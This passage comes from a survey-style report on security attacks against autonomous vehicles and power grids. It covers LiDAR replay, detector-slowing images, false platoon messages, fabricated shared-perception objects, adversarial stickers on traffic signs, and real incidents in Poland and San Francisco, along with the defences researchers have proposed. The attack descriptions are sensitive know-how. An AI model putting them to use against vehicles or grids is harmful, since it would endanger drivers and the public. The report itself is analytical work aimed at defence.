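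In a simulation, the Autoware driving system controlled a car with three LiDARs in a model of Tokyo's Nishi-Shinjuku district. The attacker impersonated the LiDARs and sent old scans with new timestamps. In one scenario, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at a junction. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disrupted the car's estimate of its own position, and it sometimes left its lane or hit a kerb. The results show that these failures can happen, but they don't include a success rate over many trials.

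### The attacker's foothold and the proposed defences

DejaVu requires access to the car's internal network, much more access than a roadside LiDAR spoofer needs. Shahriar and colleagues list three ways in: a physical connection, a remote break-in through the entertainment, communication or update systems, and malicious parts or code added during manufacture. The attacker must then learn how the sensors and network fit together. The team has not tried the attack on a physical vehicle, where ordinary variations in network latency could make the timing harder to control.

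Someone with this much access might be able to falsify the measurements directly. But changing only the time leaves each scan genuine, so a program that looks for unnatural patterns in the points will find none.

The first defence is to protect the timestamps. Each sensor would get the time from a secure hardware clock, add a sequence number and sign both. The car would also compare several time sources, in case one of its clocks is wrong. A second defence is to compare the scans with the car's measured motion. If the wheels and inertial sensors show that the car has moved 3 metres but successive scans show no movement, the scans are probably old. When the data may be out of date, the car can slow down and leave more space.

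Shahriar and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise the usual similarity between camera and LiDAR data over three consecutive pairs. The table gives the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Constant delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| nuScenes | 0.985 | 0.881 |

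These scores are good for a research prototype but probably too low for a car to brake on every alarm. At ten pairs a second, the detector would make 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 360 false alarms an hour. Random delays are harder to detect because they sometimes leave the data briefly aligned. Shahriar and colleagues warn that the detector may also fail in unfamiliar traffic or against an attacker who adapts to it.

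### Slowing the perception software

An attacker can also create latency without entering the car's network, by showing the camera something that gives the software too much work. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and discards duplicates. In the worst case it compares every pair, so n boxes require

n(n − 1) / 2

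comparisons. *Overload* (2023) describes images designed to exploit this by making a detector propose as many objects as possible.

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that raised the number of candidate boxes in one common detector from 101 to about 19,000. By the formula above, this raises the worst-case number of comparisons from 5,050 to about 180 million. The time may grow by a smaller factor, because processors can make many comparisons at once.

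In an early version of the attack, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (*Phantom Sponges*, 2022) computed a single pattern that slows the detector on many images. The pattern adds phantom objects but preserves the real detections, which helps the attack go unnoticed longer.

According to the survey, DetStorm, an attack designed for physical objects, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second would travel 243 metres. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) cites SlowTrack, an attack on camera-based driving systems that raised the crash rate to 95 per cent, and proposes training detectors to resist such attacks.

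Newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression and do the same amount of computing however many objects they find. *TrackFlood* (2026) tested whether this solves the problem. An attacker can still make the detector report phantom objects, which the tracker must try to match with the objects it is already following. Small changes to the image, of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, slowed the tracker substantially but the whole system only modestly. The trackers that spent most of their time on matching missed no deadlines. Severe delays appeared only when the attacker could make larger changes, so the older figures are a poor guide to delays in cars with newer detectors.

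A car can also limit how many candidates it processes. This keeps the software on time, but the limit may exclude a real pedestrian if the phantoms score higher. Measuring the processing time also helps, because the car can then slow down when its software is running late.

### Cooperative cruise control

Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead, usually by radar, and cannot respond until the gap or the relative speed changes. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the car ahead also transmits its acceleration by radio. The follower can start braking before its radar detects a change, so a group of vehicles, called a platoon, can drive closer together.

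A simplified model shows how the safe gap depends on latency. Each car tries to stay h seconds behind the one in front, a distance that engineers call the time headway, and responds to changes after a latency of d seconds:

h × acceleration(t) = speed of the car ahead(t − d) − own speed(t − d)

For a single follower, this is the simple delayed loop from the theory of delay with a gain of 1/h, so its delay margin is πh/2. A platoon has a stricter limit. If the speed of the car ahead oscillates at frequency ω, the follower's speed oscillates too, and the ratio between the two swings is

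ratio = 1 / √(1 + h²ω² − 2hω sin(ωd))

This ratio stays at or below 1 for every frequency only if h is at least 2d. Engineers call a platoon that meets such a condition string stable, because disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car.

With a latency of 0.5 seconds and a headway of 0.8 seconds, each follower is stable on its own, since its delay margin is about 1.26 seconds. But when speed oscillates with a period of about 4 seconds, each follower amplifies the swing by up to 12 per cent, so after ten followers it is three times as large. A headway of 1 second, or 30 metres at 30 metres per second, stops the growth.

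If the transmitted acceleration reduces the effective latency to 0.2 seconds, a headway of 0.4 seconds is enough, and the gap shrinks to 12 metres. If the radio then fails, the latency returns to 0.5 seconds, and at this short gap each follower could enlarge some swings almost fivefold. The cars have to fall back to radar and widen the gap to 30 metres. Adding those 18 metres takes 9 seconds at a speed difference of 2 metres per second, and the platoon is vulnerable until then.

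Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability*, studied different patterns of message loss, which can disturb a platoon enough to risk a collision. Earlier fallback methods switched to on-board sensors but kept the same headway, whereas theirs adjusts the headway to network reliability. Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, also widen the gaps as network quality falls. Their controller keeps its distance from a virtual vehicle ahead, and they use a mathematical method to guarantee stability while the headway changes. They tested it in simulation and on small-scale vehicles, so the results are evidence about the control method but not about how full-size cars would behave in traffic.

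### False messages within a platoon

Falsified accelerations can be more dangerous than missing ones, because they don't prompt the follower to fall back. Suppose the leader brakes from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared, while false messages report that it is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The follower acts on them for half a second, then switches to its radar data and brakes as hard as the leader. It needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid a collision. The 30-metre gap for radar is enough, but the 12-metre gap that the radio made possible is too short, even with a few extra metres.

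*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) deals with false accelerations of this kind by combining the messages with on-board sensing. In *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, Eslami and Yu (2026) estimate the false part of each message so that the controller can compensate for it. They prove that the platoon's errors remain bounded however large the false signal becomes, provided its rate of change is limited. A sudden jump, such as a false report of hard braking, may violate that condition. They tested the method only in numerical examples.

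Developers have also trained platoon controllers by reinforcement learning. *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) uses recorded motorway traffic to compare a controller that receives messages from other vehicles with a similar one that does not. The controller with messages responded faster when the leader braked suddenly and damped the resulting oscillations sooner. That benefit depends on the messages being prompt and accurate, and the study leaves broader tests of robustness to future work.

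*Robust Longitudinal Control for Vehicular Autonomous Platoons Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a controller trained with only two vehicles and then tested in larger simulated platoons. An added term that accumulates past spacing errors helped it cope with slopes, wind and different communication patterns. The study leaves communication delays, false messages and attacks to future work. *Multi-Timescale Control and Communications with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses delay by giving the controller its past actions and the observed delay as extra inputs. Learned grid controllers can use the same remedy, but it is vulnerable to forged timestamps in both settings.

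Of these experiments, *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) comes closest to an attack on a learned follower, although it used no false data. A program learned to drive the car in front so as to cause a collision, and it caused collisions with a follower trained to imitate recorded driving. One of its strategies was to alternate between high and low speeds until the follower approached under strong acceleration, then brake as hard as possible. A learned controller can thus fail when its measurements are accurate but the behaviour measured is unusual, so a test with false messages would also need a comparison with equally unusual true ones.

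### Fabricated objects in shared perception

Some experimental systems share much more than acceleration. In collaborative perception, a car combines its own sensor data with data from nearby cars, which can reveal a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. Cars can share their raw LiDAR points, the feature maps that a neural network computes from those points, or bounding boxes around the objects they detect. Feature maps are the most common choice in research because they need less bandwidth than raw points and preserve more information than boxes.

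In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who controls one participating car. They simulated 300 scenarios for adding a false vehicle and 300 for removing a real one, each with three to five connected cars and a target within 30 metres of the victim. The table shows the results of the attacks and of the team's own defence.

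| Shared data | Attacker's goal | Attack succeeded | Attack detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | Add a vehicle | 86.0% | 83.8% | 2.0% |
| LiDAR points | Remove a vehicle | 87.3% | 81.2% | 5.6% |
| Feature maps | Add a vehicle | 90.0% | 83.4% | 2.0% |
| Feature maps | Remove a vehicle | 99.3% | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| Finished boxes | Add a vehicle | 98.7% | 80.8% | 2.7% |
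| Finished boxes | Remove a vehicle | 0.3% | – | – |

The last row suggests that sharing finished boxes is a useful precaution. The attacker cannot delete a box that an honest car has contributed, so hiding an object almost never works. Inventing an object is easy, but a false vehicle will usually cause unnecessary braking, which is less dangerous than driving into a real vehicle.

The success rates use a lenient definition, since an added vehicle counts as a success if the victim's detected box overlaps the intended place at all. But the attacks tolerated realistic faults, succeeding at least 60 per cent of the time even when the network lost 10 per cent of messages.

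The team also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at MCity, a test site built to resemble a town, and applied the attacks to the recordings. In one, the victim was turning right and a false vehicle appeared to cross its path in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds. Baidu's Apollo software stopped the car. In another, the attack hid a vehicle approaching from behind as the victim merged into that vehicle's lane. The hidden vehicle reappeared in the last five of 50 frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision. No cars actually collided, since the attack ran on recorded data.

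### Checking shared data against other witnesses

In this defence, each car shares a simple map that marks the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. The system raises an alarm if the combined perception shows a vehicle where an honest car's map marks free road, or if it shows no vehicle in an area marked occupied. The whole check takes 92 milliseconds, just within the 100 milliseconds between LiDAR scans.

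In their summary, Zhang, Jin and colleagues say it detects 91.5 per cent of attacks with 3 per cent false alarms, but their table shows lower detection rates for individual attacks. If a 3 per cent false-alarm rate applied to every scan, a car would receive a false alarm about every three seconds. Many of these "false" alarms concern real vehicles whose boxes are badly placed, so they could still be useful as warnings, but they would not justify emergency braking.

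The check also needs an honest car that can see the disputed area. In the simulations, which had at least three connected cars, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. On a road with few connected cars, there may be no other car that can see the disputed area.

Latency weakens the defence as well. When the researchers delayed LiDAR frames at random by 100 milliseconds and kept false alarms below 5 per cent, the system found only 35 per cent of the anomalies caused by added objects and 15 per cent of those caused by removed ones. Correcting each map for the movement of the objects on it raised the figures to 60 and 40 per cent. That correction depends on timestamps, so an attacker who can falsify them may be able to hide false objects more easily.

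A later attack, described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), avoids large contradictions by shifting the apparent position of a real car in the next lane by up to half a metre per frame, so that it seems to be moving into the victim's lane. The earlier defence ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, and moving a 4-metre car half a metre sideways creates a conflict of only 2 square metres. A much lower threshold would produce more false alarms from ordinary positioning errors.

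The victim's tracker and predictor then turn these small shifts into a false lane change. In closed-loop driving simulations, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 75 per cent of scenarios. The opposite attack, which makes an approaching car seem to stay away, increased the risk of collision in 40 per cent of scenarios. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of the attacks. A new defence that focuses on the objects most relevant to the car's next move detected 58 to 84 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The attacker needs a copy of the perception model, which is realistic if every participating car uses the same one.

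### What a digital signature proves

A valid digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. This keeps outsiders from inserting messages or altering those of honest cars. But in both studies of shared perception, the attacker controls a legitimate participant and changes the data before the car signs it, so a message reporting a vehicle that does not exist still carries a valid signature.

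Shared data can be false even if the sender is not an attacker. If someone spoofs a car's LiDAR, the car will sign the false points and share them. Secure hardware that protects the perception software from tampering would not prevent this, because the error enters through the sensor.

Signatures make it possible to identify a car that repeatedly sends false data and exclude it later, but they are less help in judging a report when it arrives. Suppose two cars can see a junction that is hidden from a third, and one reports a clear road while the other reports an approaching lorry. Both signatures will be valid, and a majority vote will be tied, so the third car should slow down until its own sensors can see the junction.

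## Reviews and product tests: how far laboratory attacks carry over

Many experiments so far have tested only one part of a system, such as a sensor, a detector or a state estimator. An attack that fools one part may still fail in a complete vehicle or grid, because other parts can correct or ignore the error. Two reviews have counted how often vehicle researchers checked whether attacks affected the complete system, and one team has tried published attacks on production cars. Such evidence is harder to get for grids, because outsiders cannot experiment on a grid that is supplying customers.

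### From a sensor error to a physical effect

Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced the attacks in 121 papers, published between 2015 and 2025, from the sensor to the movement of the vehicle. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 do not show whether a second sensor would have contradicted the false data.

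An attack also has to be precise enough, last long enough and take effect close enough to the vehicle. Some attacks work only in particular traffic situations. The review's example of a phantom vehicle in the LiDAR data shows how these conditions interact.

Precision is how closely the error matches the one the attacker wanted. Weather, sensor noise and the attacker not knowing the car's exact equipment all reduce it. A stationary phantom needs little precision, because a false car half a metre out of place still appears to block the road. A moving phantom needs more, because shifts in position between frames change its apparent speed. In the tests on the VLP-16 LiDAR, false points shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames, which at ten frames a second looks like a speed of 3.5 metres per second.

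The phantom also has to persist across frames. If the detector accepts it in 80 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent of the last, it will appear in six frames in a row only 26 per cent of the time. The car's tracker makes this easier for the attacker, because it keeps following an object through a few missed frames. It also makes it harder to hide a real car, because it keeps following that car for a while after the detector misses it.

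This attack is hardest when the fake car must appear close, because a real car at that distance reflects so many laser pulses that a convincing imitation needs a dense and accurate pattern. It is easier to fake an object at medium range that the prediction software expects to move into the autonomous vehicle's path.

Whether the software predicts this depends on the traffic situation and the software's design. Baidu's Apollo uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. In other cases, it bases the prediction largely on the lane. On a well-marked road, Apollo might therefore predict that a phantom in the next lane will stay there, and the car would not brake. Apollo may also make no prediction at all for an object that is barely moving. This would defeat a published attack that used small detection errors to make a parked car seem about to move. Researchers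 who connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor themselves can easily leave out such details.

A complete system can also make an error worse. In recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the vehicle as a new object and discarded its history, which left the predictor with too little data to forecast its path.

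Fifteen other specialists each checked the review's error diagram for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the diagrams correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53 per cent approved of how the diagrams represent uncertainty. The review excludes end-to-end learned driving and network attacks on connected vehicles, including false data shared between cars.

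### Whether fusion protects a car

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Only 7 attacked sensor fusion, and only 15 included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they studied. The two reviews cover many of the same papers, so their agreement about the lack of testing is not independent confirmation.

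Khan and colleagues argue that fusion also opens new weaknesses, because an attacker can exploit the rule that reconciles the sensors. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence both for this claim and for the protective effect of fusion. LiDAR spoofing attacks that had worked against LiDAR alone could not disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion. The researchers then designed a "frustum attack" specifically for fusion systems.

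The frustum attack works because a camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. The box around a car in an image corresponds to a long, widening region of space called a frustum. If an attacker places false LiDAR points at the wrong distance within a real car's frustum, the points still appear consistent with the image, so the attacker has to deceive only the LiDAR.

Fusion can also protect against one kind of attack while making another easier. Suppose an attacker can fool the LiDAR 80 per cent of the time and the camera 10 per cent of the time, independently. The table shows how often the attack succeeds under three simple fusion rules.

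| The car reports an object if | Inventing an object | Hiding an object |
|---|---|---|
| The LiDAR detects it | 80% | 80% |
| Both sensors detect it | 8% | 82% |
| Either sensor detects it | 82% | 8% |

Requiring sensors to agree stops most phantom objects but makes it slightly easier to hide a pedestrian than with LiDAR alone. Fusion networks combine data in more complicated ways, but their designers must also choose what to do when sensors disagree.

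Delayed data can also cause sensor fusion to fail. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in a recorded scene by one second, BEVFusion missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.

Khan and colleagues tried to demonstrate a coordinated attack by adding a picture of a pedestrian to a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scan. The detector, PointPillars, reported a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. This is weak evidence that such an attack can fool a fusion model, which combines camera and LiDAR data. Khan and colleagues call PointPillars a fusion model but also list it among detectors that use only LiDAR. In its standard form it does not use the camera image, so the false points alone may have produced the pedestrian.

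The test was also entirely digital. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to get an infrared pattern past the camera's filter and coordinate the two attacks to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds.

The stronger evidence that fusion can be a weakness comes from attacks designed against it, such as the frustum attack and the attack on fused satellite and LiDAR positions. These attacks do not justify removing sensors, because fusion still stops some attacks that were not designed to defeat it. The success rates of single-sensor attacks therefore probably overstate the risk to cars with fusion. But a carmaker has little reason to rely on its fusion system until someone who knows how it works has tried to defeat it.

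### Published attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on commercial cars. The attacks use printed stickers to make a trained detector miss a traffic sign. They are adversarial perturbations rather than sensor spoofing, but with both kinds of attack, a laboratory result may or may not carry over to a product.

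The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limit signs and one recognised both. The cars' software is secret, so the team computed stickers that fooled two publicly available detectors and hoped they would also fool the cars. They used three published attack methods, which gave 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park.

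The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred between academic detectors.

Both successful attacks fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition. One used a method that had transferred in only 18.9 per cent of the original tests, so a commercial system can be easier to fool than an academic one. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, had also worked on an unnamed production car in the original study, but it failed on all four cars here. A test on a single car is therefore a poor guide to others. A team using the right sticker could have reported a success rate of 100 per cent on this car but zero on any of the other three.

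With only three runs per combination, a sticker that worked a third of the time would still fail all three in 30 per cent of tests. Wang and colleagues think more runs would probably give the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. They could not do 30 runs per combination because that would have taken ten hours or more, and the light would have changed.

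The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars deleted a sign from memory only after passing its position.

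To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach, because the car needs to detect the sign only once. Earlier papers usually reported the average share of camera frames in which an attack worked. Wang and colleagues instead divide the approach into m intervals, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in those intervals, then

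chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

With five intervals and a success rate of 50 per cent in each, an attacker would hide a real sign 3 per cent of the time but fake one 97 per cent of the time. The team applied the first formula to stop-sign attacks measured outdoors on academic detectors. The last two columns are averages over six detectors the attacker had no access to.

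| Attack | Average per frame, known detector | Whole approach, known detector | Average per frame, other detectors | Whole approach, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

So an attack that worked in about half of all frames would rarely hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory. Faking a sign is much easier. The version of SIB that creates false signs had an estimated success rate of 64.2 per cent on the six other detectors, about five times SIB's rate for hiding signs.

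The formulas treat the intervals as independent, which is doubtful because the same sticker and light affect all of them. If success in one interval makes success in the next more likely, the formulas underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often faking attacks do.

Memory also cannot fully explain why so few stickers worked on the cars, since two stickers fooled a car that remembered signs and none fooled the car that did not. Wang and colleagues could not determine the cause because they had no access to the cars' software.

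The low speed may have made the attacks harder. A car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and 2.2 seconds at 30 mph, so in the tests it had about six times as long to detect the sign as it would on an ordinary road. On the other hand, the team measured only whether the sign appeared on the car's display, and a driver who sees a stop sign can obey it even if the display doesn't show it.

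Sensor fusion probably did not protect these cars. Wang and colleagues found evidence of sign recognition in 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands. For 12 of those 13, including all the brands they tested, the manuals and websites mention only a camera for this feature. Stored maps could not have helped either, because the team had put up the signs temporarily.

### How realistic grid tests are

Most studies of false data in grids use standard test grids from the engineering organisation IEEE, according to *False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*. The most popular have 14 and 118 buses. Many researchers generate measurements with simulation software such as MATPOWER, while others use emulators, physical testbeds or data from phasor measurement units. Standard grids make results easier to compare, but their layout and electrical properties are public. A simulated attacker therefore starts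 with the matrix H, which a real attacker would have to steal or estimate.

The equations are often simplified too. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) notes that many state estimators in industry use the full alternating-current equations, and calls for more research on attacks against these estimators. The linear attack on the three-bus grid still worked under a more accurate model, but that grid is an easy case because it has only three lines and no losses.

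The survey also recommends hardware-in-the-loop tests, which suppliers such as ABB and Siemens already support for other purposes. A real-time simulator calculates the grid's voltages and currents and feeds them to a physical device, whose response goes back into the simulation. This can show how the device handles late messages, bad timestamps and its own error warnings, but the behaviour of the wider grid is still simulated.

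Researchers also have little data on real attacks to compare their tests with. *Investigating Man-in-the-Middle-based False Data Injection in a Smart Grid Laboratory Environment* (2021) explains that privacy and security concerns limit what scientists can learn about cyber incidents in power grids, so they usually study synthetic copies. It describes a laboratory setup in which an attacker between two devices alters the messages they exchange. Such a laboratory can show that an attack works on real equipment, but without incident data it is hard to tell how closely the attack resembles real ones.

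Tests with physical equipment can reveal effects that a simulation would easily miss. In the experiment by Shepard and colleagues, the false time persisted after the false satellite signal stopped. A simulation in which the error ended with the signal would have shown a quick recovery.

The hardware tests by Haider and colleagues and by Victorio and colleagues mainly showed that defences can run fast enough. None of these experiments attacked a working grid, so they are good evidence about how devices respond to false or late data, but much weaker evidence about whether a blackout would follow.

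### Biases in the published evidence

Published results can make attacks look easier than they are. Teams whose attacks fail have less reason to publish, so successes are probably over-represented. Many papers also assume the attacker has full knowledge of the target. Khan and colleagues found that attacks on LiDAR and radar usually assumed such knowledge, and that attacks without it were largely confined to cameras. Zhang, Luo and colleagues make a more extreme assumption. Their attack uses false satellite positions to distort a car's LiDAR data, but the attacker needs the victim's own LiDAR scan to calculate those positions.

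Results can also be hard to reproduce. None of the teams behind the three sign attacks had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Their version of one attack succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time under similar conditions, compared with 60.5 per cent in the original paper. Small differences in setup can evidently change a success rate a great deal.

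Other limits make attacks look harder than they are. Because carmakers keep their software secret, Wang and colleagues tested stickers designed for other detectors. A determined attacker could buy the car and adjust a sticker until it worked. Khan and colleagues say researchers have published few attacks on several sensors at once because these require expensive, synchronised equipment and expertise in several fields. A well-funded attacker might not face the same obstacles. Khan and colleagues also found no studies of attacks that degrade a car's perception gradually over a long period.

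Confidentiality makes it hard to tell which of these biases is larger. Under their agreement with the manufacturers, Wang and colleagues did not reveal which car their stickers had fooled. This gives the manufacturer time to fix the problem but prevents other researchers from checking whether it has. Manufacturers and utilities may also have unpublished tests showing that their systems are safer or less safe than the academic evidence suggests.

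## Incidents in operating grids and vehicle fleets

Power grids and robotaxi fleets in service have failed in ways that laboratory tests rarely cover. Between December 2025 and October 2026, attackers cut Polish wind farms off from their operators, robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan, and interference with satellite navigation produced false positions across the Gulf. These incidents affected complete systems with real operators and traffic, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because several things often went wrong at once and the organisations involved have published only part of what they know.

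### Poland: wind and solar farms lose contact

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers disabled equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The official account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team.

A wind or solar farm connects to the grid at a substation, which is usually unstaffed. There, a remote terminal unit sends measurements to the distribution operator, the company that runs the local grid, and relays the operator's commands back. The attackers got in through remote-access equipment that required a password but no second proof of identity. They then corrupted or deleted the software on the terminal units.

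The distribution operators could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. It also concluded that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The attackers blocked data at the farms instead of falsifying or delaying it, and CERT Polska's account of the farms mentions no learned controller. Blocked data could still cause such a controller to make errors. Suppose each farm reported 20 MW just before the attack, and its output then fell to 8 MW as the wind dropped. A controller that reuses the last value it received would overestimate generation by 12 MW per farm, or 360 MW across 30 farms. Governors would still respond to the shortfall, but a controller that planned line flows from the old figures would be using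 wrong inputs, so it needs a way to detect missing data.

At a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the attackers did stop a generator. CERT Polska disclosed this in August, more than seven months later, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers switched off the industrial controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, then locked them with a password. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

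CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers moved from a wind farm to the plant through a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with its sites. Devices on that network could reach one another as well as the operator, a configuration CERT Polska found to be common in Poland.

The Polish attacks weaken the objection that the grid simulations give the attacker unrealistic access. The attackers explored the smaller plant's network for a week before they acted. At a much larger heat and power plant, suspicious activity had begun in March, before the final attack, which security software blocked. Such an intruder might have time to learn how a controller responds to its inputs. But someone who can switch off a turbine directly has little need to deceive its controller. Deception is more useful to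 an attacker who can alter measurements but not commands, or who wants the damage to look like an accident.

CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

In December 2015, attackers did cut power to customers in Ukraine by shutting down part of the grid. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the attack affected 250,000 people, although it wrongly calls the attack Stuxnet, the name of earlier malware used against Iran. The 2022 loss of satellite links to German wind turbines more closely resembles the incident at the Polish farms, because both were communication failures.

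### San Francisco: late answers to waiting cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the city, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car first asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer.

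Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers began to arrive late. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and started parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

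The failure was a delay in the part of the control loop that depended on people. Nobody attacked the cars, and Waymo says they recognised the dark traffic signals correctly in the vast majority of cases.

In a queue of this kind, a moderate rise in demand can turn a wait of seconds into one of minutes. If ten assistants each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, the typical wait is short. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes for an answer. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo has not published its staffing. Waiting cars also add to congestion, which can lead to more requests.

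Waymo and the city have published several figures about the outage, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed that day | Does not show how many crossings needed confirmation |
| 829 | Waymo cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm | Not all were there at the same time |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more, logged as needing outside help | Includes stops caused by ordinary traffic; one car can account for several |
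| 63 | Cars that people had to retrieve | May include cars parked out of the way of traffic |
| 42 | Separate incidents with self-driving cars reported to the city between 2 pm and midnight | The city considers this an undercount |

The first figure comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the second and third come from its filing. The count of retrievals comes from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). In its summary of a public hearing, the authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area. It evidently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, which stopped just under twice each on average.

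Many of the 1,593 stops happened for other reasons, such as congestion or another driver's erratic behaviour, so they don't show that nearly a quarter of the 7,000 crossings went wrong. The 63 retrievals fit Waymo's statement that more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Neither figure gives the length of the stops, which matters most to the traffic behind them.

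*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car had blocked its route. Another car obstructed firefighters on their way to the substation fire, and a third blocked a fire crew elsewhere. One public transport vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars on the day of the outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

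Delays affected the city's requests to move the cars as well as the cars' own requests for help. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, so suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets.

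### Stopping as a fallback

An autonomous car that cannot determine how to proceed needs a fallback that works without a driver. It tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping is usually sensible for one car on a quiet street, because a remote assistant has time to look at the scene and other traffic can go round.

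Whether stopping is safe depends on where it happens. The industry's scale of automation distinguishes level 4 systems, which can reach a safe state by themselves, from level 3 systems, which rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition should set a minimum standard for that safe state. He suggests that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

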